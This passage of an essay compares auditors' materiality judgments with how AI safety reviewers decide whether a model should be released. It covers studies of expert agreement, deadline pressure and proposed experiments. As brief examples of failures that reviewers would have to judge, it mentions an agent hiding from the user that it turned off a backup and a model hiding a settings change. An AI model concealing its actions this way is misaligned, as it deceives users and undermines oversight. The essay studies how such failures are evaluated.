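Auditors' materiality figures vary too. In *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019) used a regulator's inspection files on 4,284 yearly audits by the eight largest US firms. They found that the figures varied substantially around 5% of pre-tax profit, but that a company's profit, revenue and assets together accounted for about 90% of the differences in dollar amounts.

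Company size alone could explain most of the 90%, because any auditor would set a higher figure for a company that earns $10 billion than for one that earns $10 million. Two auditors might still choose quite different figures for the same company. The files don't show whether they would, because each company had only one auditor at a time.

Choudhary and colleagues found that auditors with looser materiality thresholds worked fewer hours, charged less and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients more often had to restate their accounts.

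Eilifsen and Messier (2015), in *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms*, found that eight of the largest US firms gave their auditors very similar guidance on which benchmarks to use, so the firms' manuals don't explain the variation. AI companies could likewise adopt nearly identical safety frameworks and still make different decisions about similar models.

*A Meta-Analysis Of Empirical Materiality Studies* (Vance, 2011) combined 42 American studies covering 14,033 materiality decisions. The average threshold was 8.52% of net income, but individual results ranged from 0.44% to 54.64%. This range overstates how much people disagree, since they were judging different kinds of error. For example, the average threshold was 4.32% for bribes and 15.20% for leases, so people treat a small illegal payment as more serious than a larger technical mistake.

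Vance also found that auditors averaged 9.18%, company managers and directors 7.00%, and bankers and credit managers 10.76%. The differences were not statistically significant, but they are relevant to Brennan and Gray's (2005) point in *The Impact of Materiality* that managers and auditors have to guess what readers of the accounts would consider important, and may guess differently. People who judge a model on the public's behalf have the same difficulty.

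### Pressure to find an error immaterial

Some evidence suggests that auditors are more lenient when it suits them or their clients. In Vance's data, people who answered questionnaires or judged invented cases set an average threshold of 7.52%, while real accounts and working papers implied 11.76%. The difference was not statistically significant, but we would expect it if people become more lenient when a real client is involved.

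Deadlines may have a similar effect. *Do auditors' perceptions of materiality change in response to approaching deadlines?* reports an experiment in which auditors rated a problem as less material when they found it under heavy deadline pressure that was their own fault. They were also willing to test fewer items and accept more errors among them. Once the deadline had passed, they rated problems as more material. A safety team that starts testing late and finds a serious failure just before launch is in a similar position. The developer could reduce this bias by giving the decision to people who would not be blamed for a delay.

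Enron is an extreme case. According to a news report quoted by Brennan and Gray, its auditors recommended corrections that would have cut its earnings by $92 million between 1997 and 2000, then let the company leave them out as immaterial.

It is often hard to tell this kind of bias from honest confusion. Ho reported that Choudhary could not say whether the managers in the study of 2,500 audits who left errors uncorrected were misapplying the guidance or using it opportunistically.

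### What AI safety experts agree on

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how well AI systems that act in the physical world, such as robots, understand and respond to risks. Two experts separately checked whether each response identified the source of the risk, chose the right next action and, where applicable, included a suitable clarifying question or safety constraint.

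The study measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of judgments that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The two experts scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

Broader judgments are much less consistent. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Working alone, four researchers scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

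| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so 53% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.06. Agreement can also be low outside AI safety. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists comparing pairs of research ideas agreed about 61% of the time.

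Baig and colleagues give a higher figure, estimating that experienced researchers match the study's final labels 77% of the time. Those labels cover 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had also scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Experts therefore often agree on cases that one of them finds clear, but a release committee cannot limit itself to those cases and will spend most of its time on unclear ones.

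Choosing between proposals is also only partly comparable to judging failures. The value of a proposal depends on research that nobody has done yet, whereas a reviewer of a failure can read what the model did and ask who would have been hurt, which should make agreement about failures easier. But the researchers only had to say which proposal was better, while a release committee has to decide whether a failure is bad enough to stop a release. Its members could rank ten failures identically and still disagree about how many should block the model. The study also cannot show how commercial pressure affects experts, because nobody in it stood to lose a product launch.

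Neither study asked experts to rate how serious a failure was. Murray and colleagues' cybersecurity experts came closer, since they estimated quantities that determine the harm, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. OpenAI used a single AI monitor to grade both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol when comparing them, which avoided disagreement between raters. But its severity scale depends on what a reasonable user would strongly object to, and a monitor can apply that standard consistently while its grades still differ from most people's judgments.

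### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used Claude Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The percentages are approximate, but the different causes suggest different remedies.

In 32% of cases, one researcher misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one did not know about earlier work. An evaluation file with clear records and relevant background should prevent many such disagreements.

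Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Reviewers of a failure might similarly disagree about whether a model that hid a settings change would also hide a deleted file, and they could test that.

In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and more testing would not have resolved that. Reviewers may similarly agree that a model is more useful and slightly less honest than the last one, but disagree on whether that is acceptable. The developer or a regulator should decide how much weight to give honesty relative to usefulness before the reviewers see a particular model.

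### Making judgments more consistent

A written list of factors works best when people can answer its questions from the record. Reviewers will nearly always agree on whether an agent told the user that it had turned off a backup, but less often on whether the concealment was "serious." The researchers in TASTE had a written scoring guide and still began at 53% agreement. A list can also give others something to challenge. Acito and colleagues found that the SEC was more likely to dispute a company's conclusion if the company had conceded that a qualitative factor counted against it.

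Having reviewers rate a failure separately before they discuss it should keep the most senior or talkative person from deciding for everyone. TASTE gives this idea only modest support. Agreement rose after discussion only among researchers who were strongly confident, and 30 of the 58 preferences behind that result came from one person, whose agreement rose from 59% to 62%. The study also had no group that went straight to discussion, so we can't tell whether rating separately first made a difference. Separate ratings are still worth having because they take little effort and record how much reviewers disagreed before discussion.

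Averaging the ratings may not help. When Baig and colleagues averaged the early scores of two discussion partners, agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for strongly confident individuals. A majority vote helps much only if each reviewer is fairly reliable. If each is right 53% of the time, a majority of three is right about 54%.

Published precedents could show reviewers how others handled similar cases, but they can also spread a bad standard. The SEC's correspondence is public, so companies can learn from it that a weak argument about low earnings is likely to succeed. Reviewers may also copy the wrong feature of a precedent. When Baig and colleagues showed AI models the researchers' past judgments, only some models got better at predicting new ones. The models often relied on simple clues, such as which techniques a researcher liked. People may rely less on such clues, but a precedent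 should still state the reason for the decision and which facts would have changed it.

Of these remedies, requiring people to explain their judgments has the most direct evidence. Johnson et al. asked professional auditors to judge the risk that each of 20 inventory items would become obsolete. They told one group that someone would review its judgments and ask for an explanation, and told the other that its answers were anonymous. The auditors who expected a review agreed with each other more and had better insight into their own judgments. But people can also agree because they all give the answer they think the reviewer wants. A developer should therefore ask for written reasons before senior executives state their preference.

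A second reviewer may add little if they start from the first one's conclusion. The SEC was in roughly this position because it read each company's argument before deciding whether to object. It challenged about 16% of the explanations and explicitly disputed the size of the error in only 6.4% of cases, although most of the explanations involved an error above 5% in at least one period. Acito and colleagues consider this deference defensible because the judgments were subjective and they found little evidence of manipulation. For an AI release, the second reviewer should read the test records and write down a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. That takes more time, so a developer might reserve it for close results and failures that involve concealment.

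### Giving several teams the same file

An experiment could show how consistent release decisions are, and auditing researchers already run similar ones. In Messier and Schmidt's *Offsetting Misstatements* (2018), 143 experienced German auditors judged a case with two errors that partly or wholly canceled each other out. The researchers varied the size of the errors, whether they were in the same account, and whether the client applied pressure.

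For AI, researchers could prepare 20 evaluation files based on real models, with the developers' names removed. Each file would include the test scores and a sample of the raw records, and describe the safeguards and planned use. Twenty-four teams of three would read every file. Each member would first decide alone whether to release, delay or block the model, and estimate the likely harm. The team would then decide together.

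Each file would come in two versions, identical except that one would include a launch date a week away. Every team would see ten files with the launch date and ten without it, and each version of a file would go to half of the teams. If the teams stopped 40% of the models with no launch date and 28% of those with one, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance and would show a bias toward release. Other versions could change whether the model's output included an admission of its mistake, or whether the team would have to defend its decision in public.

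The files should mostly describe borderline models, because teams that block few models will often agree by chance. If two teams each blocked a random 10% of models, they would agree on 82% of them, even though kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero. A few files should come from past releases whose outcomes are known, such as the GPT-4o update, because teams can agree with each other and all be wrong. The researchers would have to exclude anyone who recognized one of these releases.

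If each file took a day, the full experiment would take 1,440 working days of expert time. A pilot with six teams and ten files would take 180, which a government institute or a group of developers could provide.

The results would help developers choose between approaches. If teams usually reached the same verdict whatever the launch date, developers could rely more on judgment in context. If teams agreed with each other but became more lenient before a launch, the decision should go to people with no stake in the date. If their verdicts differed, the estimates of harm would help explain why. Teams that disagreed about the likely harm would need better evidence, while those that agreed about it would need a rule about how much harm is acceptable.
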